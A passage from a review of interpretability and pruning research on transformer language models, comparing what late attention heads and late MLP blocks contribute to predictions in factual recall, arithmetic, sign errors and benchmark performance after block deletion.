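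The result makes it hard to say that a particular MLP stores a fact. When the researchers gave all later layers the subject's final state but replaced its earlier states with those of another subject, the model lost the answer in 45% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Later positions must therefore also draw on the subject's earlier states. For about 15% of the sets, some of this transfer had to happen in layer 0, before the model is likely to have computed the attribute. In those cases, attention may pass on the subject's identity, and other positions may then compute the answer.

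Hochman and colleagues patched whole layers, so they can't separate what attention does at the subject from what MLPs do there. They didn't try every combination of layers, so there may be more routes than they found. They also don't know whether the model uses the deeper routes when nobody intervenes.

### Heads that erase a prediction

Late attention also removes content. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that mostly attend to the current token and may write roughly the negative of what they read there, possibly to free space in the residual stream. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a more specific kind of erasure by one head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small (layer 10, counting from 0).

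In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head's query reflects that prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its matrix Wʰ then turns what it reads there into a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This makes "war" more likely without raising its logit. If "love" and "war" were the only candidates, with logits of 6 and 5, subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" would raise the probability of "war" from 27% to 73%.

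The weights support this account. In a simplified calculation with one source token at a time, the token the head attended to was among the ten it lowered most for 85% of the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, a prediction of that token matched the token's own key better than any other key. McDougall and colleagues then kept only the part of the head's output that lowered the logits of source tokens, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model already predicted most strongly. This reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the output distribution in ordinary web text.

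Most of the head's effect on the model's loss was direct, so direct attribution captures it well. Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. After the researchers removed the three main name-copying heads in the indirect-object task, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads, because they had less copying to suppress.

Copying appears to develop before suppression during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared heads that copy names with heads that suppress them in two models with 160 million parameters. It traced the training of one model, in which the copying heads had a reliable effect by step 1,800 and the suppressing heads only by step 6,000.

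Other work has found suppression in different tasks. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several right answers, which the model gives one after another. In the deeper layers, attention to answers already given lowered their logits, while attention at the last token raised the logits of all the answers, especially the next one due. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help move the model away from its original answer when a prompt is negated. Replacing their outputs with those from the prompt without the negation undid 21% of the change in preference between the two answers, compared with 2% for random sets of heads. In Gemma 3 4B, the selected heads undid 30% and random sets 12%, so the effect was less specific to the selected heads.

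### Heads that switch on neurons in later MLPs

A head can also affect the answer by activating a neuron that writes it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied "next-token neurons", whose output vectors strongly favour one token. In GPT-2 Large, these neurons were concentrated in the last layers. For each neuron, the researchers found prompts that activated it strongly, and scored every earlier head by the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights.

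Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in phrases like "peaked at number one" and from another in phrases like "passport number", but it writes the same vector in both cases.

These examples are clearer than the average case. GPT-4 described when each head was active, then used the description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the predictions scored 0.575 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5 on a balanced set.

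If the normalisation stays fixed, a neuron's input before the nonlinearity is the sum of contributions from the embedding and all earlier blocks. Suppose two heads contribute 2 each and everything else contributes −1. A ReLU neuron then has an activation of 3. If each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the logit of "as", the neuron adds 2.4. If the heads' outputs don't directly change that logit, direct logit attribution assigns all 2.4 to the MLP and nothing to the heads. Removing either head would lower the logit by 1.6, and removing both would switch the neuron off and lower it by 2.4.

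Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the last-token MLPs in Pythia might build on what relation heads write, so some of the MLPs' direct effect may be due to attention. The dot product alone can't show how much, because it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if a head were removed.

### Does late attention create content or transport it?

There is a strong case that late attention is the main source of new content at the last token in factual recall. Information about the subject can reach that position only through attention. Attention selects the answer from a state in which it ranks about 1,000th, and the answer then ranks first in attention outputs about twice as often as in MLP outputs. In Pythia, the last-token MLPs raised the right answer less than they raised its alternatives.

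In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each language, so the model had to identify the passage's language to answer. Mazaheri patched in individual outputs at the last position from a prompt in another language, then measured how strongly that other language could be read from the residual stream a few layers later. At layer 39 of 64, patching the attention output had 85% of the effect of patching the whole stream, while patching the MLP output had the opposite effect. No tested MLP in that part of the network made a positive contribution. Attention contributed about 16 times as much when the task required the language as when it didn't. Layer 39 is only about 60% of the way through the network, so the result doesn't establish what the last quarter does.

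The main objection is that late attention selects information earlier MLPs have already computed and moves it to the last token. Geva and colleagues' own results support this, since extraction suffers when attention receives the subject's early states, and early MLPs do most of the enriching of the subject's representation.

That objection doesn't follow from the architecture alone, because a head's matrix can itself store facts. Let uₖ be a row vector for country k and vₖ one for its capital, and suppose the u vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If

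Wʰ = u₁ᵀv₁ + u₂ᵀv₂ + u₃ᵀv₃ + …

then uₖWʰ = vₖ, and the head turns each country into its capital without help from any MLP. The matrix can hold only as many exact pairs of this kind as the head has dimensions, but it can hold more if some interference between them is acceptable. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) analyses both attention and MLP weights as memories of this type. The mappings that Geva and colleagues found in head weights suggest that real models use the possibility for some facts.

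The MLPs need not store the facts either. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer can store all of a subject's attributes in the subject's embedding, rather than in attention or MLP weights, and use a small MLP to select the one requested. A set of attention heads, one for each relation, can also make the selection without an MLP. When they trained small transformers on invented facts, the MLP learned to select. They then froze the MLP and replaced the subject embeddings with suitable ones for new facts, and the model still gave the right answers.

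Even where the objection holds, the MLPs responsible are early ones at the subject's position, so it doesn't show that late MLPs at the last token produce the answer. The case for late MLPs is stronger where attention transfers only the subject's identity, as with the country names in GPT-2 small, because the model must then do at least part of the lookup after the transfer.

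## What happens when late attention or late MLPs are removed

If late attention mostly moves information that earlier blocks have computed, a model should be able to work without the attention blocks that come after the transfer is complete. Researchers can test this by deleting those blocks, which is equivalent to zero-ablating several blocks at once. Most of these experiments come from pruning research, so they usually report benchmark accuracy instead of logits.

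If deleting a block doesn't hurt performance on a particular test, the model can do without that block on that test. The block may still normally write a lot, because other blocks may compensate for its absence or the test may not depend on what it wrote. When deletion does hurt performance, the drop can overstate the block's importance, as with any zero ablation.

### Scoring blocks by how little they turn the stream

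He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ranked blocks before deleting them. If X is the stream before a block and Y is the stream after the block has added its output, the score is

S = 1 − cos(X, Y)

They computed the scores on 256 text samples and deleted the lowest-scoring blocks in one step, without retraining.

The score depends only on the angle by which a block turns the stream. For an update at right angles to the stream, with relative size r,

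S = 1 − 1/√(1 + r²) ≈ r²/2

An attention output one tenth as long as the stream therefore scores 0.005, while an MLP output three times that length scores 0.042, more than eight times as high.

The comparison has to include the stream itself. When He and colleagues compared a block's input with its output alone, the ranking was useless: deleting four attention blocks left an average accuracy of 39.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 65.0% under the proper score. (They label these results Mistral-7B, but the numbers match their results for Llama-2-13B.)

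Deleting attention blocks from the top down is simpler than choosing them by cosine score, and it works almost as well for small deletions. When He and colleagues deleted the last eight attention blocks from Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the average on the four benchmarks was 66.9%, against 67.0% for the intact model. With 12 blocks deleted, the average was 61.5% for the top-down rule, 64.8% for the cosine score and 39.4% for random choice.

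The ranking of blocks depends on the score used. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) used an entropy estimate to choose which attention blocks to delete and did better than the cosine score, again with little loss for the first 12 deletions in Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compared two calibration objectives for deleting whole layers in three model families and found that they led to qualitatively different choices, so there may be no universal ranking of layers by redundancy.

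### Benchmark scores after deletion

He and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-70B (80 layers) | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 |

Deleting attention blocks lowers average accuracy less than deleting MLPs in every model, though the gap is small in the largest one. The effect also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Llama-2-13B, deleting eight MLPs lowered accuracy on MMLU from 55.1% to 54.5%, the same drop as deleting eight attention blocks. In Llama-2-70B, deleting 16 MLPs left MMLU accuracy slightly higher than before, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 83.8% to 53.6%,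 close to guessing.

Which MLPs are deleted also seems to matter a great deal. Mistral still scored 61.7% on MMLU after He and colleagues deleted four MLPs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which deleting four cut Mistral's accuracy from over 60% to under 30%, presumably because the researchers deleted different ones.

Models can perform nearly as well without some of their attention blocks, but performance falls as more are removed. Llama-3-8B averaged 67.6% on four benchmarks when intact, 65.8% without 12 of its 32 attention blocks, and 55.4% without 16. Llama-3-70B's score did not fall when He and colleagues deleted 32 of its 80 attention blocks, and fell 1.8 points when they deleted 40.

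These deletions are late in the network but usually spare the last layers. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) lists the order in which the cosine score selects attention blocks. Counting layers from 0, the first 12 selected in Llama 3.1 8B are layers 18 to 29, and the final layer, 31, is 17th. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first 32 are layers 40 to 71, so the last eight layers keep their attention. He and colleagues also found that deep MLPs and deep whole layers scored low, apart from the last. This agrees with the finding that updates grow again at the end of the network.

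Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, used the cosine score to choose which attention layers to remove from the original LLaMA-13B. It selected layers 25 to 40, which are all the attention layers at the top of the 40-layer model. Removing them lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks only from 67.8% to 66.4%.

The same deletion harmed ordinary next-token prediction much more. Saikumar and Varghese measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text. It rose from about 5.1 to 8.6, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 40%. Their own method also deleted 16 attention blocks but kept a few of the late ones. With that method, perplexity rose only to 6.9, while benchmark accuracy was about the same, at 66.6%. Late attention therefore helps predict ordinary text in ways that hardly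 affect scores on these benchmarks.

Part of that contribution is easy to replace. When Saikumar and Varghese deleted 20 attention blocks from Llama-2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to about 14. Training small additions to the attention blocks' weights for 2,000 steps brought it back down to about 6.3. The training text came from the same dataset as the test text, so the recovery may be smaller on other text.

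### Matching parameters or running time

Deleting eight MLPs removes more parameters than deleting eight attention blocks. Saikumar and Varghese count about 67 million parameters in a LLaMA-7B attention block and 135 million in an MLP. The difference is larger in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, whose attention heads share keys and values in groups. Based on the models' published dimensions, an MLP is about 4.2 times as large as an attention block in Mistral-7B and 4.7 times as large in Llama-2-70B.

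The results of He and colleagues allow some comparisons at roughly equal numbers of parameters:

| Model (intact score) | Deleted blocks | Parameters removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (68.2) | 8 attention | 0.84 billion | 68.1 |
| Llama-2-13B (68.2) | 4 MLP | 0.85 billion | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-13B (68.2) | 16 attention | 1.68 billion | 66.1 |
| Llama-2-13B (68.2) | 8 MLP | 1.70 billion | 61.9 |
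| Mistral-7B (70.3) | 12 attention | 0.50 billion | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B (70.3) | 4 MLP | 0.70 billion | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-70B (73.9) | 40 attention | 6.0 billion | 71.5 |
| Llama-2-70B (73.9) | 8 MLP | 5.6 billion | 72.5 |

In Llama-2-13B, attention is still clearly easier to remove. In Mistral-7B, deleting attention and deleting MLPs lower the score by similar amounts, even though the deleted MLPs hold 40% more parameters. In Llama-2-70B, deleting MLPs lowers the score less, but this result depends on how much is removed. Deleting 32 attention blocks from the 70B model removes 4.8 billion parameters and lowers the score by only 0.1 points, so most of the drop from deleting 40 comes from the last eight.

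The case for deleting attention is much stronger when judged by running time. He et al. timed the models on prompts of 2,048 tokens followed by 2,048 generated tokens. Deleting four attention blocks from Mistral-7B made it 10% faster and lowered its score by 0.4 points, while deleting eight MLPs made it only 6% faster and lowered its score by 16.9. The advantage grows with text length. In LLaMA-7B, Saikumar and Varghese found that an attention block takes nearly twice as long as an MLP at about 3,000 tokens and three times as long at 7,000.

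Comparing deletions that remove equal numbers of parameters is useful for saving memory, and comparing deletions that save equal time is useful for improving speed. For studying how attention and MLPs divide the work within a layer, the most relevant comparison removes equal numbers of blocks, because every layer has one of each. If deleting MLPs does more damage in that comparison, the difference between the blocks is real, but it may be partly due to the MLP's larger size.

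Deleting attention also loses some of its advantage over deleting MLPs when the task depends on a long prompt. He et al. gave a long-context version of Llama-2-7B between 2,000 and 14,000 tokens of labelled banking queries, then asked it to classify a new query into one of 77 types. The intact model averaged 65.6% accuracy. Deleting eight attention blocks reduced this to 48.0%, a far greater loss than on the standard benchmarks, and deleting eight MLPs reduced it to 39.0%. Deleting four MLPs, which hold about as many parameters as eight attention blocks, left accuracy at 54.6%, so deleting attention did more damage per parameter on this task. The test used only 100 queries, so differences of a few points mean little.

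### Do late attention blocks learn to write nothing?

Saikumar and Varghese propose an "attention suppression hypothesis", in which deep attention blocks learn during training to suppress their own outputs, so that the model relies on the residual stream and the MLPs instead. They argue that if the cosine between the stream before and after an attention block is close to 1, the block's output must be close to zero. This doesn't follow, because an output that points in the same direction as the stream also gives a cosine of 1. Their direct measurement is better evidence. In LLaMA-13B, the norm of the attention output was about 30% of the stream's norm in layers 5 to 16, less than 15% after layer 22, and 8% in layer 40.

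Their pruning method, Gate-Norm, looks for the cause in the weights. For each attention block, it multiplies the query matrix by the transposed key matrix and takes the size of the result:

m = ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When m is small, every pair of tokens gets nearly the same attention score, so the softmax weights them almost evenly and each head writes an average over the positions available to it. Saikumar and Varghese delete the blocks with the smallest m, which requires no text and takes less than a second for a 13-billion-parameter model. In the first LLaMA-13B, 12 of the 16 blocks they chose were also among the 16 with the lowest cosine scores, and in the second, 14 were.

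A block with a small m hardly distinguishes between tokens, but the average it writes could still be a long vector. Gate-Norm therefore finds blocks that fetch little specific information, not necessarily blocks that write little. In their proof, Saikumar and Varghese subtract the part of the output that is the same at every position before they calculate the cosine, while the score He and colleagues use includes that part.

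Later work makes it less likely that training causes the whole effect. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found attention redundancy even in models with random weights. They attribute it to sparse attention patterns, overly similar token vectors, and the small magnitude of attention outputs. Their earlier study had followed MAP-Neo-7B through training. Attention scored lower than the MLPs at every stage, and the difference grew during training mainly because the MLPs' scores rose.

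### When the last token no longer needs the prompt

Researchers can disrupt the input to late attention instead of deleting the attention itself. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the residual stream at every position except the current one, in four 32-layer models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced the streams after a chosen layer with random vectors of the same length. In another, they froze the streams at that layer, so all higher attention blocks received the same states from those positions.

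Three of the models had to name the capitals of 194 countries. Freezing the upper half of the layers, or using random vectors in roughly the top 30%, barely reduced accuracy. Starting lower often reduced accuracy to nearly chance. Replacing the states for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt changed the answer from Rome to Paris in the lower two thirds of the network, but had no effect in the top third.

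Freezing the states at earlier positions still lets late attention fetch information from the prompt, so a good result shows only that the model doesn't need further processing at those positions, whether by late attention or late MLPs. Replacing the states with random vectors destroys the information, so if performance holds up, the model no longer needs to fetch that information.

Other tasks were more sensitive to these changes. When the answer was a phrase from a given paragraph, Llama-2-7B tolerated random vectors after layers 25 to 27, but Mistral-7B didn't reach its normal accuracy with any alteration except freezing the last two layers. In summarisation, random vectors did lasting damage to both models' performance. Both tasks require the model to take many words from the prompt, one after another, so the transfer cannot finish before the answer begins.

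Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped attention entirely from a given layer upwards. On the text tasks, this had about the same effect as scrambling the states. They also cite Press and colleagues, who trained models with the blocks in different orders and found that those with more attention in the lower half and more MLPs in the upper half tended to do better. That result avoids the problems of deletion because the models were trained with the blocks in those positions.

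Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a sharp boundary between layers 16 and 17 of the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 412+305 = ", and the model could give the sum as a single token. Yan copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another. Up to layer 16, this never transferred the first prompt's answer, and from layer 17 on it always did. Copying the stream at all the other positions had the opposite pattern.

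Yan then set every attention output to zero from a chosen layer to the top. Accuracy collapsed if the deletion began at layer 16 or below, but if it began slightly higher, the model still solved at least 99.9% of the problems it had solved before. Yan's text says the deletion is harmless from layer 17, but the results table gives about 0% for layer 17 and at least 99.9% for layer 18. Either way, keeping one more attention block took the model from failure to almost perfect accuracy, and the layers above it could work without attention.

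Removing late attention leaves only the MLPs to change the residual stream, so they must do any rewriting still needed to produce the answer. Yan concludes that MLP updates dominate after the boundary. But the study didn't delete any MLPs, so it doesn't show how much rewriting is still needed by then.

The digits' representation keeps changing after the boundary. For each possible sum of the two ones digits, Yan calculated a direction in the residual stream by subtracting the average for other sums from the average for that sum. Yan did this separately for each value of the tens column to compare the directions across contexts. Directions for the same sum in different contexts had an average cosine of 0.94 in layer 17 but only 0.41 in layer 28, although a single rotation for each pair of contexts still aligned them almost perfectly. Yan could change a digit in the answer by subtracting the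 direction for the old digit and adding the one for the new digit. This mostly failed with directions from another context unless Yan rotated them first. Yan took these measurements in the intact model, where late attention could also have contributed to the change.

The result is hard to reconcile with what Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found for arithmetic. They gave Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, single-digit addition and subtraction problems. Skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance in all cases, and they suggest that the model needs every token of the problem through to the last layer. But in their own noise test, random vectors at the earlier tokens did little harm in the top 10% of layers, which points to another explanation, at least for those layers. Skipping attention there probably removed something that attention writes even without useful input from the earlier tokens,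 such as a transformed copy of the current token or a nearly constant vector. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped the normalisation before attention, and Llemma solved only about 80% of the easier problems even with nothing skipped. The two studies differ in model, number format and method, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Where late attention does matter

In GPT-2 small, the last attention block appears to matter more than the last MLP. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) rounded the weights of one block at a time to 2 bits and measured the KL divergence between the damaged and normal models' predictions. In the last of the 12 layers, the divergence was 0.80 when attention was damaged and 0.18 when the MLP was. In layers 5 to 9 (counting from 0), damaging either block had a small effect of similar size.

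A removed block writes nothing, but a block with weights rounded to 2 bits still writes a vector, which may be misleading. The comparison therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to errors in each block's weights. Attention could score higher because rounding distorts its output more, even if removing the block would do little harm.

The last MLP was clearly important in a larger model, Mistral-7B. Skipping it raised perplexity by 3.05, and replacing its output with the average output raised perplexity by 4.51. Since using the average was worse than skipping the MLP, the MLP's useful contribution must come from how its output varies from token to token. Salfati didn't skip Mistral's last attention block, so we can't compare its importance with the MLP's.

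A block can also be necessary without doing anything complicated. Salfati replaced Mistral's entire last layer, both attention and MLP, with one linear map that had 6.3 million parameters instead of 218 million. Perplexity rose by only 1.71, less than when the MLP was removed. Replacing five layers this way raised perplexity by 151, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to the next. The study covers only two models and one dataset, and most measurements used 16 text samples. Salfati, the only author, works for fraQtl AI Research, a company that also publishes on model compression.

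Late attention also seems to help models recite their training data. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters on passages that the models could continue word for word. They made every token attend only to itself in one layer at a time, so the attention block still wrote an output but could not use information from other positions. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers, this greatly reduced exact recitation but hardly affected benchmark scores. The same change in early layers destroyed both recitation and benchmark performance.

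Exact recitation is a very sensitive measure because GPT-Neo had to reproduce 50 tokens in a row. If the change lowered the chance of getting each token right from 100% to 98%, the model would reproduce only 36% of the passages in full. Menta and colleagues also measured how uncertain the model was about each token of the true continuation, which avoids this compounding, and found the same tendency. The effect was weaker in larger models. They did not test MLPs, so their results show that late attention contributes to memorisation, but not that it contributes more than late MLPs do.

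The most recent evidence concerns where in the prompt a late MLP acts. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) zeroed MLP outputs in Google's Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that receives image patches directly as tokens. The model had to locate liver lesions in CT scans. Across 80 examples, the intact model's average loss on the correct answers was 0.653.

| MLP outputs set to zero | Loss | Examples that got worse |
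|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, layers 4–6 | 1.274 | 80 of 80 |
| Image tokens, layers 19–21 | 0.697 | 49 of 80 |
| Text tokens, layers 19–21 | 1.331 | 80 of 80 |
| Image tokens, layers 28–30 | 0.608 | 23 of 80 |
| Image tokens, layers 40–42 | 1.030 | 80 of 80 |

The same three MLPs in the middle of the network were almost dispensable at image tokens but essential at text tokens. Deleting them at all positions would have hidden this difference. At image tokens, the MLPs in layers 40 to 42 mattered much more than those in the middle.

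The model writes its answer at text positions, so a late MLP at an image token can influence the answer only if attention in a later layer reads from that token. Attention was therefore still reading from the image in the last eight layers, unlike in the capitals task, where the last token no longer depended on the prompt by that point. This attention may have been carrying useful information about the lesion, or zeroing the MLP outputs may have disturbed attention that normally ignores those tokens. Lee tested one task on a model that had not been trained for it, and did not delete attention blocks or late MLPs at text tokens.

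## Which block writes a particular answer

Deleting blocks shows which ones a model can do without across a whole benchmark. A narrower approach is to measure how much attention and MLP blocks each contribute to a single decision, such as the choice between a plus and a minus sign. Some studies using this approach find that MLPs contribute most, while others find that attention does.

### How a model commits to a wrong sign

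Agarwal and colleagues followed up the wrong sign in Qwen-2.5-72B's determinant with a much larger study. They tested five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. In both, the right sign depends on the position in the calculation. The terms of a determinant alternate between plus and minus, and every use of the integration formula adds a minus that the model must later multiply out. The researchers collected 3,253 solutions, of which 1,528 had a wrong sign but otherwise correct arithmetic and 1,725 were correct.

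They then fed each model its own solution again, word for word, and measured at the token just before the sign. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and the direction to study. Before scoring the other 2,253, they fixed six predictions for each model, nearly all with a numerical pass mark. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed. Four of the six misses came from Gemma 3 27B, where the layers chosen in advance were not the strongest.

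To see when a model settles on a sign, they applied the logit lens at every layer and measured the lead of the sign it eventually wrote over the other sign. They kept only cases with a final lead of at least 2 logits. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 72 to 97% of determinant errors, depending on the model, and for 70 to 100% of integration errors. The lead for correct signs peaked just as late, except in Gemma's determinants, where only 36% peaked in the last quarter. Late commitment is therefore mostly a feature of writing signs in general, whether they are right or wrong.

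The 2-logit rule excludes about a third of the determinant errors. Also, an answer can be settled before its lead peaks. In Phi-4, the median lead on determinant errors was already 4 logits halfway through the network and 12 at three quarters, before it peaked at 22. Answers were more clearly settled late in Mistral Small, where the median lead was still slightly negative at three quarters.

Some early peaks in Qwen are even less informative. The token before the sign is often a closing bracket from the mathematical notation, and its embedding alone favours minus by almost 5 logits. Later layers erase this lead, and Qwen's output settles on a sign only in about the last 5% of its depth.

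### Stamps and amplifiers

Because the timing doesn't show which block writes the sign, Agarwal and colleagues measured each MLP's direct effect on the lead. The largest contributions came from a few layers near the end, such as layers 77 and 79 of Llama 3.3 70B and layers 75 and 78 of Qwen. Both models have 80 layers, numbered from 0. In Phi-4, the contributions were spread more evenly over the last 16 of its 40 layers.

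These late MLPs work in two ways. A "stamp" pushes towards the same sign regardless of which sign the model is about to write, while an "amplifier" strengthens whichever sign already has the higher logit. The table gives the average direct contribution, in logits, to the sign the model wrote when it got a determinant wrong.

| MLP | Model wrote minus | Model wrote plus | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | Stamp |
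| Gemma, layer 58 | +2.18 | −0.98 | Stamp |
| Llama, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | Amplifier |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +0.97 | +1.56 | Amplifier |

A negative number in the third column means that the MLP pushed towards minus even though the model wrote plus. Qwen's stamps also did this in correct answers. The model still wrote plus in those answers because the MLP in layer 77 pushed hardest towards plus when plus was correct.

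All the stamps identified push towards minus. The researchers suggest that models learn this from mathematical text, which marks negative results with a sign but usually leaves positive ones bare. They haven't measured how often each sign occurs in training text, but they found the stamp in layer 78 of Qwen's base model, so it was there before instruction tuning. On the same texts, its average push on minus answers was 3.44 logits in the base model and 4.82 in the tuned one.

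An amplifier directly affects the answer, but its output depends on a preference already present in its input, which attention or an earlier MLP may have put there. A stamp writes nearly the same thing every time, so swapping its output between runs reveals little. When the researchers replaced the outputs of Qwen's two stamp layers during correct answers with those layers' average outputs during errors, the lead changed by less than 0.3 logits and no answer changed.

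### Removing heads and MLPs

Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of each block at the token before the sign, because direct effects alone aren't enough to settle the comparison with attention. The table shows their results for determinant errors. The direct effects come from the cases used to choose the layers, and the last column from the held-out cases.

| Model | Direct effect of top-ranked head | Direct effect of strongest MLP | Change in lead without five late MLPs |
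|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.00 | +2.89 | −1.24 |
| Llama | −0.53 | +3.06 | −4.25 |
| Mistral | +0.43 | +0.53 | −0.32 |
| Phi-4 | +2.89 | +1.72 | −0.19 |
| Qwen | +0.36 | +1.12 | −2.52 |

Comparing one head with one MLP favours the MLP, because a layer's attention output is the sum of dozens of heads. Even so, Phi-4's top head had a larger direct effect than any of its MLPs. Zeroing that head lowered the lead by only 0.46 logits, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

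Other single heads mattered little too. Removing Qwen's top head lowered an average lead of 5.19 logits by 0.17. Removing a single MLP also had a small effect in most cases, but removing Llama's last-layer MLP lowered the lead by 1.79 logits. That is close to its direct effect of 1.72 on the same cases, as one would expect when only the normalisation comes after it.

Removing five MLPs together had a much larger effect in Llama and Qwen. On integration errors, Llama's lead fell from 14.61 logits to 7.52, whereas 40 random sets of five layers lowered it by only 0.29 on average. The paper describes the removal in one place as subtracting the part of the output along the sign direction and in another as mean ablation, so the comparison with zeroed heads is inexact.

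A more serious gap is that the researchers rarely removed attention on the same scale. They zeroed a whole attention output only in layer 77 of Qwen, which corrected none of 191 errors. They didn't test groups of heads in Llama, Phi-4 or Qwen, reasoning that heads with no effect individually would have none together. Their MLP results undermine this reasoning, since several MLPs had little effect individually but a large effect together.

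In Gemma, several heads in layer 60 of 62 had almost no direct effect on the sign. But when the researchers zeroed all the candidate heads that supported the wrong sign, the lead on held-out integration errors fell by 0.80 logits, compared with 0.91 for the five MLPs. They argue that the MLPs still matter more, citing a fall of 1.73 logits, but that figure covers only errors with a starting lead of at least 2 logits. Across all the errors, the two effects are nearly equal.

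The researchers conclude that these heads work through later MLPs. This is plausible, because only the MLP in layer 60, the two blocks of layer 61 and the final normalisation come after them. However, the researchers didn't test this by blocking any of these routes. On determinants, the same heads had much less effect, lowering the lead by 0.16 logits, compared with 1.24 for the MLPs.

### Why Phi-4 resists the same intervention

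The researchers also tried to change the sign by editing two late MLP outputs. If m is an MLP output and d is a vector of length 1 along the sign direction, the edit is

new m = m − α (m·d) d

At α = 1, this removes the part of the output along d. At α = 3, it reverses that part and doubles its size. The table shows how many of the answers with a wrong minus sign changed sign at α = 3.

| Model | Determinants | Integration by parts |
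|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 cases. But the original edit removes minus signs in general, including correct ones. In Llama, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants and none of the 72 correct plus signs.

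Phi-4's wrong signs are hard to change mainly because they have a very large lead. The median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The edit cut Phi-4's lead to roughly 58%, which would leave about 10 logits in the median case. Editing a single MLP at α = 12 still changed 12 of 57 determinant errors, so the direction does affect the sign.

The edit also changed only two of the fifteen MLPs that made positive direct contributions on determinants, and those two supplied only 19% of the total. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as redundant writing, because replacing the outputs of all fifteen with averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. Their figures imply that the fifteen directly contribute much more than that, very roughly 15 logits in total.

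Redundancy may explain this gap, or mean ablation may miss constant contributions. Phi-4 wrote minus in 88% of its errors, so averages taken from similar positions would contain much of the same push towards minus.

Attention may also contribute more in Phi-4 than the single-head tests suggest. When the researchers combined the edit at α = 1 with zeroing attention that amplified the sign, the lead fell by 6.70 logits on held-out determinants. Removing five MLPs had lowered it by only 0.19. The two interventions treat the MLPs differently, so the gap doesn't measure attention's share, but that share could be substantial.

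The researchers propose that amplifiers resist this kind of edit and stamps don't. But Llama, which has the clearest amplifier in the study, changed sign in 81% of integration errors. The size of the lead and the number of layers that support it explain Phi-4's resistance better.

### Attention as the stronger writer

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. In one task, the model had to say whether a goal was short-term or long-term. Each of the 160 prompt pairs contrasted a goal such as cooking a warm dinner with one such as becoming a top chef. The prompts in a pair had the same length and differed only in the goal.

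The researchers patched one block's output at a time at the last token and measured how much of the original logit difference was restored. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, at 0.308, where 1 is full recovery. The strongest MLP, in layer 27, reached 0.131. Attention in layer 30 had nearly as large an effect as attention in layer 24, so attention also had the largest single effect within the last quarter of the network.

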